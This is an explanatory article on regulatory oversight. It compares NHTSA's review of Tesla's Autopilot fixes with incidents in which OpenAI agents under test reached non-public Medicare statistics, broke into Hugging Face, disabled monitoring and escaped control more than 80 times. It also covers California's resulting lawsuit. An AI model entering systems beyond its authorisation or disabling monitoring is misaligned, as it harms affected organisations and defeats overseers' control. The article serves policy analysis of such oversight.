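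By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the update works. NHTSA is not known to have published a decision on that question by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began investigating. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, was reported as engaged. A system can be engaged without causing the crash, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to tell whether it did.

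NHTSA moved its separate investigation into FSD to a more thorough stage in March 2026 and widened it to 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *САЩ прекратиха разследване срещу Tesla за дефект в 2.6 млн. коли*. A month later it closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone, because the crashes were few and minor. It warned that closing the inquiry did not mean there was no defect.

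NHTSA has also closed an investigation into Teslas losing power steering. According to The EV Report, the agency cited Tesla's recall and found that complaints had fallen since the software update. NHTSA said it would keep monitoring the fix. Complaints are a better test of steering failures than of driver inattention, because drivers notice when steering fails but may not notice their attention wandering.

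### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model undergoing evaluation gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the access internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by emailing a publicly available address. Emails and texts also revealed delays within the Australian government, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not tell the public for nearly two weeks or more.

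OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He added that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

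On 12 August OpenAI could easily have sent partial information to the agency that runs Medicare. It could have told the agency privately when its model got in and what the model appeared to have reached, and promised another message in a week. The agency could then have closed the gap and searched its own records for other intruders, and attackers would have learned nothing from the message.

OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records or other sensitive data. The government has set up a task force to investigate the breaches. OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor models more closely during training. Immediate notification would address the complaint about delay. Of these measures, only the closer monitoring could help prevent an agent from breaching another government website, and nobody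 outside the company is known to have tested it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after more than a year of dealings with the company over safety. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) quotes their letter: "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." Bonta later approved the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

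After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta was investigating by early September, served a subpoena in October and sued in November. The lawsuit concerns a new hazard, agents that escape their tests, while the 2025 letter was about chatbots and vulnerable users, so the two are not steps in a steady climb up the pyramid. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, opened in 2021, took 28 months to lead to a recall.

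IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that unsafe testing was a *public nuisance*, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

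AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not all confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

California is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. Those penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as violations by each defendant, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead. A court order on testing could matter more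 than either sum because it might reduce the hazard.

After California sued OpenAI following the Hugging Face hack, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's models have also got out of test environments, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

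No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI has announced that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the case will probably depend on what the company knew beforehand and whether its public assurances were misleading. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Medicare breach happened almost a month before the attack, which supports the claim that OpenAI's tests were already poorly contained. But if OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, as it says, the breach doesn't show that the company had been warned.

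The lawsuit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta cites the company's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that reports 80 escapes may have looked harder for them than one that reports none, but a rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. Authorities can weaken that incentive by punishing concealed incidents more heavily than promptly reported ones, and by asking every leading developer for the same figures.

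OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. British Columbia has sued the company, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a school shooting. These allegations concern different hazards from California's.

### What a regulator needs to judge a series of fixes

NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a good model for AI regulators. The agency asked Tesla to list every relevant change, including those outside the recall, with its date, version and purpose. It also asked which software the car was running in each crash since the recall. Without this information, a regulator can't tell whether a crash happened because the latest fix failed or because the car never received it.

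The agency also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. Without a prediction, a company can describe almost any result as progress. Before an AI company adds a barrier to a test environment, it could say how many escape attempts it expects the barrier to stop.

Regulators can learn little from a count of incidents unless they also know how much the company used its agents. If the agents escape ten times in one month and five times in the next, the company's safeguards may have improved, or it may have run the agents for half as many hours. Regulators need to know how many hours the agents ran and how closely the company monitored them, since weaker monitoring also leads to fewer recorded escapes.

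Regulators also need evidence that the company does not control. NHTSA had its own test track and crash reports from several sources. An AI regulator could use reports from organisations whose systems an agent entered, tests by embedded evaluators, and statements from staff whom the law protects when they speak. It also needs the power to stop a product or test while the evidence is unclear. Otherwise a company can keep a doubtful fix in place for years while the inquiry continues.

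A company may answer every question and still leave the hazard in place. Several signs suggest this:

- *It reports how widely it has delivered a fix, but not what the fix achieved.* Tesla's figure of 98.8% is useful, but it would be the same if the update prevented no crashes.
- *The fix depends on the people it is meant to protect.* An optional setting does little for drivers who don't know they need it.
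- *It fixes only the example in the regulator's letter.* The chatbot company might correct the dose of the medicine the regulator named and leave the same error in its advice about others.
- *It promises to report the next failure faster.* This helps the victims respond, but the failure can still happen.
- *It makes related safety changes outside the formal remedy.* They may be good changes, but the regulator needs to see them to judge the whole series.
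- *It treats the end of an inquiry as proof that the product is safe.* An authority may close a case because the harm was minor, because the company promised a fix, or because it wants to investigate that fix separately.
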